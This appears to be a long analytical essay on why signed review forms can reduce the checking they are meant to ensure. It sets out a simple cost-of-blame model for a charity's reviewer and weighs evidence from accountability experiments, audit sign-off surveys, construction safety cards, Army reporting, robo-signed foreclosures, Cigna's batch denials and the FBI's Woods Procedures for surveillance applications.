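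A form can have this effect by removing much less than half the blame. A full check takes 2.9 hours longer than a skim and prevents an error from going out in 6 percent of drafts. The reviewer therefore gains from a full check only if 0.06 times the blame exceeds 2.9 hours, so the blame must be above about 48.3 hours. Starting from 60, it falls below that level once a form removes more than about 19 percent. Removing a fifth of the blame would triple the errors, although removing a tenth would not change her behaviour. The time she spends on the form does not affect her choice, because she spends it either way.

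### Adding inspections or a second reviewer

The charity could keep the form and inspect a few at random to see whether the reviewer did the check she ticked. With the form in place, skimming saves her 1.1 hours per draft (4.1 minus 3.0). If a manager punishes a false tick with a penalty worth 40 hours, inspecting a share q of forms adds an expected penalty of 40q hours to skimming. This exceeds the 1.1 hours saved once q is above 2.75 percent, so inspecting about 3 forms in every 100 is enough to bring back the full check.

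Such a low inspection rate is enough because the penalty applies to every false tick the manager finds, whether or not the draft had an error. Blame for an error, however, can arise in only 9 percent of the drafts the reviewer skims. The calculation assumes that the manager can always recognise a false tick. A manager who recognised only half would need to inspect at least 5.5 percent of forms. Only field trials can show whether real reviewers respond this strongly.

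In this example, adding a second reviewer lets more errors through. Suppose there is no form, and a colleague catches half of the errors the first reviewer leaves. This halves the first reviewer's expected blame, just as the form did. Her time plus expected blame comes to 0.1 + 0.045 × 60 = 2.8 hours if she skims and 3 + 0.015 × 60 = 3.9 hours if she does the full check, so she skims. Errors go out in 4.5 percent of drafts, compared with 3 percent when one careful reviewer worked alone. If she had still done the full check, the figure would have been 1.5 percent.

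The first reviewer starts skimming once her colleague catches more than about 19 percent of the remaining errors, but the colleague makes up for the lost effort only by catching more than two-thirds of them. Between those levels, the charity pays for two reviewers and gets more errors than it would with one careful reviewer. If it uses the form as well as a second reviewer, it also has to raise its inspection rate from about 3 percent to 5 percent, because skimming now saves the first reviewer 2 hours per draft.

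Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude, by different reasoning, that an employer should make each task the responsibility of just one person and group tasks by how easily it can measure them. The charity could do this by having one person check the citations, headings and house style, and another compare the figures with their sources. Each would then be the only person to blame for her part, and the person comparing figures would have no easily counted work to distract her.

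### What the results depend on

The most important assumption is that the form protects a reviewer who skims as much as one who checks. If it instead halved the blame only for a reviewer who did the full check, perhaps because someone always investigates after an error, skimming would come to 5.7 hours and the full check to 4.1. The full check would then be ahead by 1.6 hours, compared with 0.7 without any form, so a form that protected only honest work would give her more reason to do it.

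The result also depends on the starting numbers. If the signer lost 120 hours to an error, halving the blame would reduce the loss to 60, and she would still do the full check. In practice, reviewers also have more than two levels of effort. Someone who could stop after one or two hours would probably cut back gradually as her protection grew, rather than switch suddenly at 19 percent.

A form that makes the full check more accurate may not help. Even if its prompts let a full check catch every error, the reviewer's burden would be 3.2 hours for a full check, against 3.0 for a skim. Making the check quicker is more effective. With the form in place, she would go back to full checks if they took less than 1.9 hours, which the charity might achieve by having authors attach the source page for each figure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar remedy from the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz,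 who pointed out that a government might subsidise fire extinguishers for homeowners whose insurance gives them too little reason to prevent fires.

The second-reviewer result holds only if the first reviewer knows about her colleague and relies on her. It also takes the colleague's catch rate as fixed. If the colleague skims too, because she trusts the first reviewer's name on the file, even more errors will pass. But the first reviewer may dislike having a colleague find her mistakes, which would give her a reason to stay careful.

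The model's largest omission is professional pride. Many people check documents properly because they would be ashamed not to. If a reviewer would give up more than 1.1 hours per draft to avoid being someone who skims, neither the form nor the second reviewer changes what she does. The calculation then gets her behaviour wrong, though it still shows how much the charity relies on her conscience. That reliance becomes riskier as the caseload grows, since spending 1.1 hours per draft is much easier with four drafts a week than with forty.

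### What experiments on accountability found

The model assumes that people try less hard when they answer for their procedures instead of their results, but many psychological experiments suggest the opposite. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how having to answer to others affects people's judgments and choices. This research distinguishes process accountability, in which people expect to explain how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which only the result counts.

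Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) cite that review in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* for the finding that experiments tend to favour process accountability. Participants who had to justify their procedures were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project just because they had already invested in it. They also judged probabilities more accurately and searched for information more thoroughly. One explanation is that fear of a bad result makes people tense and rigid, while people who answer for their procedure can feel safe as long as it is defensible and can concentrate on how to do the work.

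On this evidence, a reviewer facing 60 hours of blame might check badly because she is anxious, and a form that relieved her might improve her work. This is a serious objection to the model, in which blame is only a reason to try harder.

However, the participants did not have anything like a review form. In most of the experiments, as Patil and colleagues point out, they did not know which procedures their evaluators would consider good. Their safest course was to anticipate every possible objection, which made them more careful. An employee who knows the approved procedure can satisfy her evaluators by following it, even if it is defective. A reviewer with a four-box form knows in advance exactly what will be acceptable. A manager would come much closer to the laboratory conditions by picking a figure from the briefing and asking the reviewer how she had confirmed it.

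*Do the Right Thing* (1999) supports this doubt with an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in ways that had little to do with process or outcome. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that the experimenters valued their views. Some of those under outcome accountability just received money for good results. People react badly to controls that imply they are lazy or incompetent, so the spot checks could make a reviewer check less. This would happen if the inspections hurt her pride and so removed more motivation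 than the expected penalty added.

The type of task also matters. Patil and colleagues describe research by de Langhe and others in which outcome accountability lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks that required considering many features together. Comparing 14,000 with the source's 1,400 is close to the first kind of task, so process accountability may suit it. Judging whether the briefing's whole argument for a flood barrier is sound is closer to the second.

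Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, weigh the same choice for intelligence analysts. They acknowledge that it is unfair to blame analysts for events they could not have foreseen, and that managers can manipulate measures of results. At the food company H. J. Heinz, for example, division managers whose bonuses depended on earnings growth changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. But process accountability can turn into "bureaucratic rituals", and analysts can waste effort convincing their superiors that they are rigorous. Organisations can combine process and outcome accountability by setting limits on how people work and rewarding results within those limits.

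The fairness argument is weaker for document review than for forecasting, because a reviewer controls whether she opens the engineering study, while an analyst has no control over whether a foreign government falls. It would be reasonable to hold the reviewer responsible for a copied figure that does not match its source, but not for a flood forecast that followed the best evidence and proved wrong.

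Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical. The experiments therefore support making reviewers explain their work to someone, but give little support for having them tick boxes. They also do not settle the model's prediction about blame, since few of them resemble the situation of a reviewer with a deadline and a familiar form.

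### How often managers protect themselves

The model also assumes that people at work weigh their own exposure against what is best for their organisation, and there is survey evidence that many do. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, define a defensive decision as one in which a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another to protect herself. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17 percent said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

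Respondents were reporting behaviour that reflects badly on them, so these figures may be too low. The sample may also be unrepresentative. The administration had about 20,000 managers, and each level passed the invitation down to the next, so any manager could stop it from going further. Artinger and colleagues suspect that managers who expected embarrassing answers from their subordinates did so, which would also make the figures too low. People frustrated by defensive behaviour may have been keener to take part, which would make the figures too high.

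Fear of legal consequences was not an important motive for most of these managers. Of the examples they gave, 35 percent concerned avoiding conflict, mainly with peers or subordinates, and 19 percent concerned giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague despite expecting that person to harm the team, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. This suggests that the 60 hours in the illustration should mostly represent trouble with colleagues.

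The illustration also left out the burden of reporting errors. A reviewer who finds one has to tell the author, who may be her superior. A full check finds errors in 7 percent of drafts and a skim in only 1 percent, so the careful reviewer has seven times as many of these conversations. Even with no form, she is better off skimming if each conversation is as bad for her as losing more than about 12 hours. In an office where people resent corrections, removing the form would not bring back the full check.

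Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for its causes rather than someone to blame. The correlation was moderate, at −0.31, and the factors in the researchers' fullest analysis together explained only about 13 percent of the variation between managers. Still, the direction of the correlation complicates the model, in which more blame produces more checking. A reviewer who fears blame can check the briefing, but she can also look for some other protection from blame, which is often quicker.

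Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject in *Coping with uncertainty*, which examines whether people make fewer defensive decisions when they feel safe to speak openly at work. They offer a first estimate that defensive decisions cost the organisation they studied opportunities worth 10.8 percent of annual revenue. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) points out that the study's hypotheses seem to test for a correlation, so they cannot establish that feeling safe reduces defensive decisions. Managers who decide less defensively may also create teams where people feel safe.

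In the 2018 paper, Artinger and colleagues advise organisations to reward the quality of a decision process, because managers cannot control how a decision turns out. They consider a process good if it relies on the best available evidence. To reward a reviewer on that basis, a manager would have to look at what she compared with what, which takes longer than confirming that she ticked every box.

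## Evidence that forms are signed without the check

The effort model predicts that a reviewer will skimp on checking when a signed form protects her and nobody looks into how she filled it in. Researchers cannot tell from the forms whether this happens, so they have to watch people at work, get them to admit it, or wait for a lawsuit or leak to reveal it.

### A safety card on an Australian construction site

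*Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) studied workers' use of the Take 5 on a major infrastructure project. The Take 5 is a written risk assessment that workers complete just before starting a job. It is common in mining, construction and energy, where it has more than thirty other names. Workers on the project carried a booklet of two-sided cards. The front of each card had spaces for the task, the date and the worker's initials, and 11 boxes to tick about matters such as safe access. The back had six empty rows for listing hazards and the controls, or precautions, against them.

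About 80 workers from several contractors took part, with 30 to 40 on site each day. Before the trial they handed in about 100 cards a month, although company policy, read strictly, required more than 2,000. Managers had been trying to close this gap by promoting the cards at inductions and daily meetings and entering each card in a monthly prize draw.

Hardly anyone read the cards. A supervisor or safety adviser might look at one while walking round the site, but this was rare and usually involved less experienced workers. Managers read some to award a monthly prize for the best card, and investigators read them after an incident. Otherwise, a missing card usually went unnoticed.

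The trial varied the rule while the same people kept doing similar work. The site's own managers gave the instructions to keep conditions close to normal.

| Phase | Length | Rule | Cards completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 weeks | Workers decide | About 100 a month |
| Intensive use | 2 weeks | At least three per worker per day | 101 a day |
| Optional use | 4 weeks | Workers decide | 8.7 a day |
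| No use | 2 weeks | Cards banned | None reported |
| Optional use | 4 weeks | Workers decide | 11.0 a day |

Workers helped set the standard of three cards each per day, after a meeting about what the cards were for. Managers reminded them throughout the day and offered a reward if the whole site complied. With 30 to 40 people present, 101 cards a day was close to full compliance. Anyone looking only at the count would have thought managers had solved their problem within two weeks.

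Workers were supposed to fill in the card at the work site, after looking around for hazards, but most often they filled it in before they arrived. One truck operator completed all three of his cards first thing in the morning, because his work was much the same every day. Another worker showed the researcher a whole booklet he had already filled in, and cards with future dates lay around the canteen. Sometimes one person completed the cards for a whole group while the others started preparing, and the researcher never saw the others pay attention to what that person wrote. A few workers filled in their cards after finishing the job.

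Havinga and colleagues looked for signs that the cards changed the work, but during the study the researcher never saw anyone visibly change a plan because of filling in a card. Workers did sometimes change their plans after seeing the site, for instance by going back to the workshop for a different tool. They often wrote down precautions that they did not take, and took others without writing them down.

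The researcher also counted signs of what the paper calls heedfulness, meaning attention to oneself, colleagues, rules, equipment, surroundings and time. These included wearing ear protection, testing equipment and acting as a spotter for a colleague. Each behaviour was about as common during the ban as during the intensive phase.

This measure could easily have missed a real effect. It sorted behaviours into five bands by number of sightings, and the top band was "more than 50". Several of the most relevant behaviours, including testing equipment and discussing how best to do a task, were in the top band in both phases, so the measure would not have shown it if workers had tested their equipment twice as often in the intensive phase. Other markers, such as eating or calling a colleague "mate", have no obvious connection with safety. The lack of any visible change of plan is therefore better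 evidence than the counts.

During the trial, no worker said that completing a card was helping to keep them safe at that moment. Experienced workers thought the cards were useful for novices, although they had mostly learned from mentors. Others thought the cards suited riskier jobs, such as work in confined spaces, but people doing those jobs did not find them helpful either. Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect, in which most people publicly support a practice they privately think is unnecessary for themselves, because they believe it helps somebody else. A form can therefore keep its support even where nobody finds it useful, since everyone can sincerely tell a manager that the site should keep it.

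Workers thought the cards could protect them from blame. During the ban, the researcher found a crew filling in cards before a risky job that was new to them, and they said they wanted to "cover their ass". On another day of the ban, heavy pipes fell off a crane in an incident involving this crew, and site managers told them to fill in a card for the same reason. Yet managers reported that workers had completed no cards during the ban, so even the count of forms was wrong.

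Workers also said it was common to update a card or write a new one after an incident, and that this could include altering the site to make it look as if more controls had been in place. They described no other occasion on which they changed the site because of what was on a card.

The trial covered only one site and did not measure accidents. Its phases were too short, and novices too few, to test whether the cards teach people about hazards over time. It was also part of a larger project on "safety clutter", meaning safety work that brings no safety benefit, so the researchers were already looking for useless paperwork. Havinga and colleagues conclude that there is no plausible way the card improves safety, but one site cannot support so strong a claim, even with their observations from other Australian workplaces. The trial does show that managers can increase the number of completed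 forms roughly twentyfold without any visible effect on how people plan their work.

Disbelief in the form explains the workers' behaviour better than lack of time does. A worker who expected to learn something about the site from the card would have had a reason to wait until he got there to fill it in. Time was still the workers' main complaint, and one older man, who was interrupted many times, spent half an hour on a single card.

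They had some grounds for doubt. The card had a question about whether the worker had appropriate equipment, but no information about which equipment was appropriate, so anyone who did not know could tick the box in good faith. The site therefore had both kinds of decoupling, because workers did not follow the procedure and would have learned little from it if they had.

### Auditors who sign for unfinished tests

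Researchers have also surveyed financial auditors about signing for work they did not do. Auditors work through a programme of tests on a company's accounts, usually within a fixed budget of hours, and sign off each test as they complete it. *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) defines premature sign-off as signing off a required step, which no other step covers, without completing the work or noting the omission.

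*Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) lists 22 earlier articles on premature sign-off and on underreporting, in which auditors record fewer hours than they worked. The rates of premature sign-off in these surveys range from about a fifth of respondents (McNair) to more than three-quarters (Reckers and two colleagues). *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (Raghunathan, 1991) reports a rate between these, based on replies from 409 people at the eight largest accounting firms.

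| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNair (1991) | 150 US staff accountants | Did it "rarely" or "frequently" | 20.7% |
| Raghunathan | 409 US audit staff | Had done it at some point in their career | About 58% |
| Raghunathan | The same 409 | Did it more often than "rarely" | 15% |
| Reckers and colleagues (1997) | 119 US audit seniors | Had done it at least once in the past year | 78% |

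In Raghunathan's survey, 58 percent of respondents had signed off prematurely at least once, and 15 percent did so more often than rarely. If both figures are right, about 43 percent had done so only rarely or very rarely. The survey can therefore support both the claim that most auditors have falsely signed for a test and the claim that few do it often.

The 78 percent figure comes from a survey of only audit seniors, who run the work on site. Raghunathan found that senior staff were the most likely to sign off prematurely. The two surveys covered different people and different periods, so the rise from 58 to 78 percent may not reflect any change in behaviour, although Arnold and colleagues suggest from it that the problem may be getting worse.

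McNair's survey also shows why these figures are hard to interpret. It covered ten ways of coping with a tight budget, which Arnold and colleagues group by firms' penalty for each. Of the 150 accountants, 63 percent admitted underreporting their hours, which carried no penalty. Sixty percent had accepted a weak explanation from a client, for which a firm would counsel them. Only 35 percent admitted to a superficial review and 21 percent to premature sign-off, both of which could lead to dismissal. Auditors may avoid the worst offences because they care about the audit or fear for their jobs. They may also be less willing to admit to them, even in a questionnaire. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but to the extent that auditors concealed premature sign-off, the 21 percent figure is too low.

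Researchers have studied time pressure more than any other cause. *Auditor time budget pressure* (Otley and Pierce, 1996), a survey of audit seniors in Ireland, found that this kind of behaviour became much more frequent as budgets approached levels that auditors thought unattainable. The relationship may not hold for the tightest budgets. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* cites a study by Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan in which premature sign-off rose as budgets tightened but fell again when they were very tight. Auditors may find it easier to ask for more hours when the budget is clearly unrealistic.

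Pierce and Sweeney surveyed junior and senior auditors at four large firms in Ireland in 1999 about behaviours that threaten audit quality, including premature sign-off, and compared their answers with those in the earlier Irish study. As a group, these behaviours had become less common as a response to tight budgets but more common overall, so tight budgets were not their only cause.

One likely reason people sign forms without doing the checks is that they do not believe the form is useful. Raghunathan's respondents most often said they had signed off prematurely because they did not think the step was essential or because they lacked time. Among senior staff, the most common reason was low risk. Willett and Page, in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, asked newly qualified accountants in England and Wales about similar shortcuts. Arnold and colleagues report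 that 60.5 percent gave budget pressure as a reason for considering irregular methods, 41.1 percent unimportant work and 30.3 percent boring work.

An experienced auditor who thinks a test is pointless, perhaps rightly, could leave it undone and say so, which would let her manager disagree. If she signs for the test without doing it, she makes the decision alone and hides it. Similarly, a reviewer at the flood charity may have good reason to trust an author, but if she ticks "every citation leads to a published source" on trust alone, the director will think somebody checked the citations.

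The effect of pressure from above is less clear. Arnold and colleagues gave 200 partners and managers in seven European countries a case about an auditor who was running over budget. Respondents thought an auditor with a history of missing budgets was more likely to underreport hours, but no more likely to sign off prematurely. This suggests that worry about one's record leads to unpaid overtime more readily than to false signatures. However, the case was hypothetical, and the respondents ranked well above most of the juniors who sign for tests.

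Managers may also encourage the practice by doing little when they find it. Hyatt and Prawitt (2011), in *The Organizational Response to the Discovery of False Sign-Off*, cite earlier experiments and interviews which found that firms did too little to discourage false sign-off once it was discovered. When a firm threatens dismissal but rarely follows through, the budget is the more immediate concern for its auditors.

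### Army officers and training that did not fit the calendar

Most auditors could have done the test if they had worked longer, but company commanders in the US Army were required to do more than they had time for. According to a 2002 study at the US Army War College, directives required 297 days of training from them, but they had only 256 training days. A decade later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory training and administrative tasks in the cycle that prepares units for deployment.

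In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, both retired officers and professors at the War College, examined what officers reported in this situation. They held discussions with "scores" of officers, including captains, former battalion and brigade commanders, and staff at the Pentagon. The officers often began by firmly denying that anyone had filed a false report. After about twenty minutes, they would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then give examples.

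One captain described squads of nine that had to take short online courses but had few computers. Each squad chose its smartest member, who took the course nine times and printed a certificate for each person. In another case, a unit in a combat zone was due for its quarterly training on preventing sexual assault. The company called its platoons on the radio, told the soldiers not to touch girls, and counted that as the training.

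False signing was also routine in performance reviews. Army rules required superiors to counsel each officer in the first 30 days and then every quarter. The officer, the superior and a more senior officer all had to initial or sign a form confirming the sessions. Wong and Gerras report that the quarterly sessions very rarely took place, and that people made up dates for them, taking care to avoid weekends. None of the three signers had a reason to object, so the extra signatures added no assurance.

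The volume of requirements was the main cause, but it would not have produced false reports if commanders had been free to say they were behind. Several officers explained that if every other commander claimed full completion, one who truthfully reported 85 percent would look like a failure. This was worse while the Army was shrinking and officers were competing to stay. A charity puts its reviewers in a similar position if it requires a completed form for every briefing and has no accepted way to send out a briefing marked "not reviewed".

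An officer could be scrupulous about one report and falsify another, depending on whether he thought anyone would use it. Officers told Wong and Gerras that they took care over requests to evacuate casualties, because everyone knew what those were for. They had less patience with storyboards, which were slides describing each incident for headquarters. One captain said he began reusing old ones after a couple of months, because he had only a few hours between missions and thought it better to spend them planning the next one. An officer who had made hundreds said he could not tell where any of them went. Another said he reported accurately when a commander would see the information, but allowed "a margin of error" when it was going to a staff and would not affect an important decision.

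The people who received the reports often knew they were unreliable. Pentagon staff said that nobody believed the compliance data, and one admitted that he had sent in bad data from his earlier post. Decoupling lasted in the Army because the figures still let headquarters answer questions from Congress on time. It did not need the general assumption of good faith that Meyer and Rowan supposed sustains it.

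Wong and Gerras claim that officers lie in the routine performance of their duties. They did not count false reports, and they chose which remarks to print, so their method supports only the weaker claim that officers of many ranks, at several bases, were familiar with the practice. A 1970 War College study had already found inaccurate reporting to be "rampant".

The training calendar gives a rough estimate without relying on confessions. Commanders were 41 days short of the 297 they needed, or about 14 percent. If a commander reported all the training complete, at least that share of it did not take place as the directives described. The estimate would be too high if units could combine several requirements in one session or finish them properly in less than the official time. It also uses figures from 2002, well before the discussions took place.

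### Mass signing of foreclosures and insurance denials

Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC signed 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, which left him little chance of doing the checks he swore he had done. Others also signed without checking, and the practice became known as robo-signing. After his testimony became public in 2010, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large mortgage companies halted foreclosures while they examined their own paperwork. In 2012, five of the largest companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

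At some companies, the person named as the signer had not even signed the document. Employees of DocX, a Georgia firm that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, signed one another's names, and several signed as a colleague called Linda Green. The firm's former head, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 over a scheme that produced more than a million documents with false signatures or notarisations. A clerk who checked only that each document had a signature would have accepted them all, though comparing the signatures could have revealed that they differed.

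Employees signed without checking because they had too many files to read, a workload the companies controlled. Foreclosures had multiplied after house prices collapsed, and the companies gave the signing to a few employees instead of hiring enough people to read the files. Doubt that the check was needed probably mattered too, since most borrowers in foreclosure really had fallen behind.

Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 mortgage companies and found affidavits by people without personal knowledge of what they swore to (*Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, 2011). The borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their payments, but some foreclosures still should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy proceedings. False attestation was therefore much more common than wrongful foreclosure on borrowers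 who had kept up their payments. This helps explain why the practice lasted, because a signer who skips a check on documents that are mostly right will seldom hear about a mistake. The borrowers whose cases were wrong still lost the protection that the affidavit was meant to give them.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that the company did not cover, and doctors then signed the denials. According to company records that ProPublica obtained, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of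 1.2 seconds each.

At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. The cause was again volume, but Cigna had also designed the process to handle it by having software sort the claims and doctors approve the results. Pressure on individual doctors may have played a part, though doctors who are shown denials in batches hardly need to be pressured to sign them this quickly.

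Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine tests and procedures, and that it approved claims automatically when the codes matched. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care because of it. Patients could still be billed, however. Cigna did not make clear what the doctors contributed. Their signatures add nothing if a denial depends only on whether two codes match, because the software has already settled that, and 1.2 seconds is too short for them to exercise medical judgement if the denial requires it.

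### Why typical rates remain unknown

None of this evidence shows what share of signed forms in any ordinary workplace were signed without the check. The surveys come closest, but they count people who have ever signed falsely. A manager needs to know how many signatures are false, and that number can be very different.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor signs 1,000 steps a year and that each signature has the same small chance p of being false. The chance that she signs falsely at least once in the year is

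1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

With p at 0.15 percent, this comes to about 78 percent, the figure that Reckers and colleagues found, and 998 or 999 of every 1,000 signatures would be honest. But the survey result would also be 78 percent if 22 percent of auditors never signed falsely and the rest signed falsely for one step in ten. Then 7.8 percent of all signatures would be false, about fifty times as many. The survey cannot distinguish these two cases, though an investor would have little reason to worry in the first and good reason in the second.

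Survey results also depend on who replies. Pierce and Sweeney received 130 usable answers to 316 questionnaires, even though they promised anonymity and had replies posted directly to them. They found no sign that the missing answers distorted the results, but their tests could not show what the people who did not reply would have admitted. The questionnaires went out through the firms' internal mail, and a partner in each office emailed staff urging them to reply, which may have made some auditors more guarded. Before designing the questionnaire, Pierce and Sweeney interviewed five people who had recently left the profession's largest firms, because they expected former employees to be more honest.

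Other surveys measure what auditors believe about their profession, which cannot show how often auditors do something. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* reports a survey in which 145 auditors at the four largest firms in Britain rated their agreement with a series of statements. They tended to agree both that auditors should not underreport their hours and that auditors knowingly do so.

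Scandals have the opposite weakness. They can provide exact numbers for one company or one signer, but they come to light because those numbers are shocking. The GMAC and Cigna cases establish that a large organisation can keep producing valid-looking signatures for a long time with almost no scrutiny, but they are not grounds for inferring that reviewers elsewhere spend seconds on each document.

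They also suggest a simple test that doesn't rely on signers admitting they skipped the check. An organisation can divide the hours its signers have by the number of forms they sign, and compare the result with the time a full check takes. If the flood charity gives a reviewer 40 working hours for 40 briefings, and a full check takes three hours, she cannot have fully checked them all. The test can show that checks were skipped, but having enough time doesn't show that they were done. The Take 5 workers had time to look round the site before filling in their cards, but most filled them in first anyway.

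Asking people about their colleagues avoids some of the problems with asking them to confess. Hyatt and Prawitt surveyed auditors about false sign-offs they had discovered and how they responded. However, this method can count only the cases that someone noticed. To estimate the real rate, someone has to sample signed forms without picking out suspicious ones, then repeat the check against the evidence. Few organisations invite outsiders to do this, but the US Justice Department's inspector general did something close to it with the FBI's fact-checking form for surveillance applications.

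## The FBI's fact-checking form for surveillance applications

When the FBI wants to wiretap or secretly search a suspected spy or terrorist, it applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The court hears only the government's side, and defence lawyers rarely get to challenge the order later, although they could challenge an ordinary criminal wiretap. The judges therefore depend on the government to get its facts right. The FBI tries to ensure accuracy with checks called the Woods Procedures, which include a signed review form.

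The FBI's procedures are probably the closest documented match to the situation of officials who sign drafts they cannot verify themselves. Several senior people sign an application that someone else wrote, about a case they did not work on. Auditors later checked a sample of these applications against the evidence, statement by statement.

### From the agent's file to the court

In November 2000, the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from FBI counterterrorism investigations. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which were meant to make applications "scrupulously accurate". The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), later examined how they worked. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes roughly these steps:

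1. The agent on the case writes a request setting out the facts, which FBI supervisors and lawyers approve.
2. A Justice Department lawyer drafts the application from the request and from further information the agent provides.
3. The agent collects documents to support every factual statement in the draft. This collection is the Woods File. The agent then signs the Woods Form to affirm that each statement is accurate and has support in the file.
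4. The agent's supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form.
5. A programme manager at FBI headquarters verifies any facts that only headquarters can confirm, under penalty of perjury. Until July 2021, this manager also swore to the court that the whole application was true.
6. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to gather foreign intelligence, and that normal methods could not reasonably obtain it.
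7. The attorney general, or one of a few senior officials who can act in that role, approves the application, and the department files it with the court.

Only the agent and the supervisor had to compare the whole text with the documents. The headquarters manager typically did not know the case in detail and relied on the signed form. The director's certificate covered the purpose of the surveillance and whether other methods would work. An application therefore reached the judge with very senior officials' names on it, but its accuracy still depended mainly on the agent and the supervisor.

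Some facts needed more than a supporting document. If the application used information from a confidential informant, the informant's handler or another authorised person had to confirm that the application described the informant's reliability correctly. Surveillance of a US person (mainly a citizen or permanent resident) could last up to 90 days before the FBI had to apply for a renewal. When applying for a renewal, the agent had to verify the new facts and re-verify the old ones.

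### The applications on Carter Page

The procedures attracted little public attention until December 2019, when DOJ OIG reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. It found significant errors or omissions in all four. For example, the applications overstated the record of Christopher Steele, an informant whose reports the FBI relied on. The Woods Procedures required the FBI to show the description of Steele to his handler, but nobody did. The handler told investigators that he would not have approved it. The Justice Department later concluded that at least two of the four applications had not established probable cause, the legal standard for the surveillance.

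The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019) responded to reports that FBI staff had given the department's lawyers false information and withheld facts that hurt the FBI's case. The order also says that an FBI lawyer apparently meant to mislead an agent about whether Page had been a source for another government agency. That agent swore to the facts in the fourth application. Even a conscientious signer can swear to something false if a colleague misinforms her.

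### What the auditors found

DOJ OIG then examined whether the Page applications were an anomaly. In early 2020, its auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications concerning US persons from more than 700 those offices had submitted over five years. They looked in each Woods File for documents supporting the application's statements and discussed the gaps with agents and supervisors where they could.

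The inspector general sent the FBI the first results within months, in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020). The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of the 29 applications, and for three of those it did not know whether the file had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all 25 of the others, averaging about 20 per application and ranging from fewer than five to about 65.

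The court ordered the government to investigate these preliminary findings. Lawyers from the FBI and the Justice Department rechecked all 29 applications, this time using case files and other records as well as the Woods Files. They reported to the court 209 errors in 27 of the applications and judged four of the errors material. Concerns the auditors had raised accounted for 162 of the errors, and the FBI's own recheck found the rest.

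The auditors counted another 209 statements that lacked adequate support in the Woods File but for which the FBI later found documents elsewhere. The two totals match by coincidence. Together they make 418 failures to follow the procedures, or about 14 per application.

The department sorted the 205 errors it considered non-material into five groups:

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
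| Statement differs from its source | 93 | The application said the target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, but the document named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | The application dated a review of records to November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
| Typographical error | 38 | A quotation read "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No support found anywhere | 17 | The application said an informant got information from the target's relative, but the document did not say where the informant got it |
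| Wrong source named | 15 | The application credited social media for information that came from an informant |

The four material errors were in three applications. One application said the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target did so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. Another said a target supported a particular group when the evidence showed support for a cause. The other two errors were a misleading date for a target's use of a financial account and a missing statement about an informant's reliability.

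"Problems in all 25" sounds as though the applications were mostly wrong, but they were not. According to the FBI, the first 14 applications it rechecked contained about 2,651 factual statements, and it reported 64 errors in them. That is an error rate of 2.4 percent, with an average of about 189 statements per application. If errors fell at random at that rate, the chance that an application contained none would be

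(1 − 0.024)¹⁸⁹ ≈ 0.01

or about one in a hundred. Agents could therefore get nearly everything right and still almost never produce a perfect application. However, the form did not ask them to attest that nearly everything was right. The agent and the supervisor both signed for every statement, and none of the 29 applications met that standard in full. The two in which the government found no errors also had problems, since one had no Woods File and the other contained statements that its file did not adequately support.

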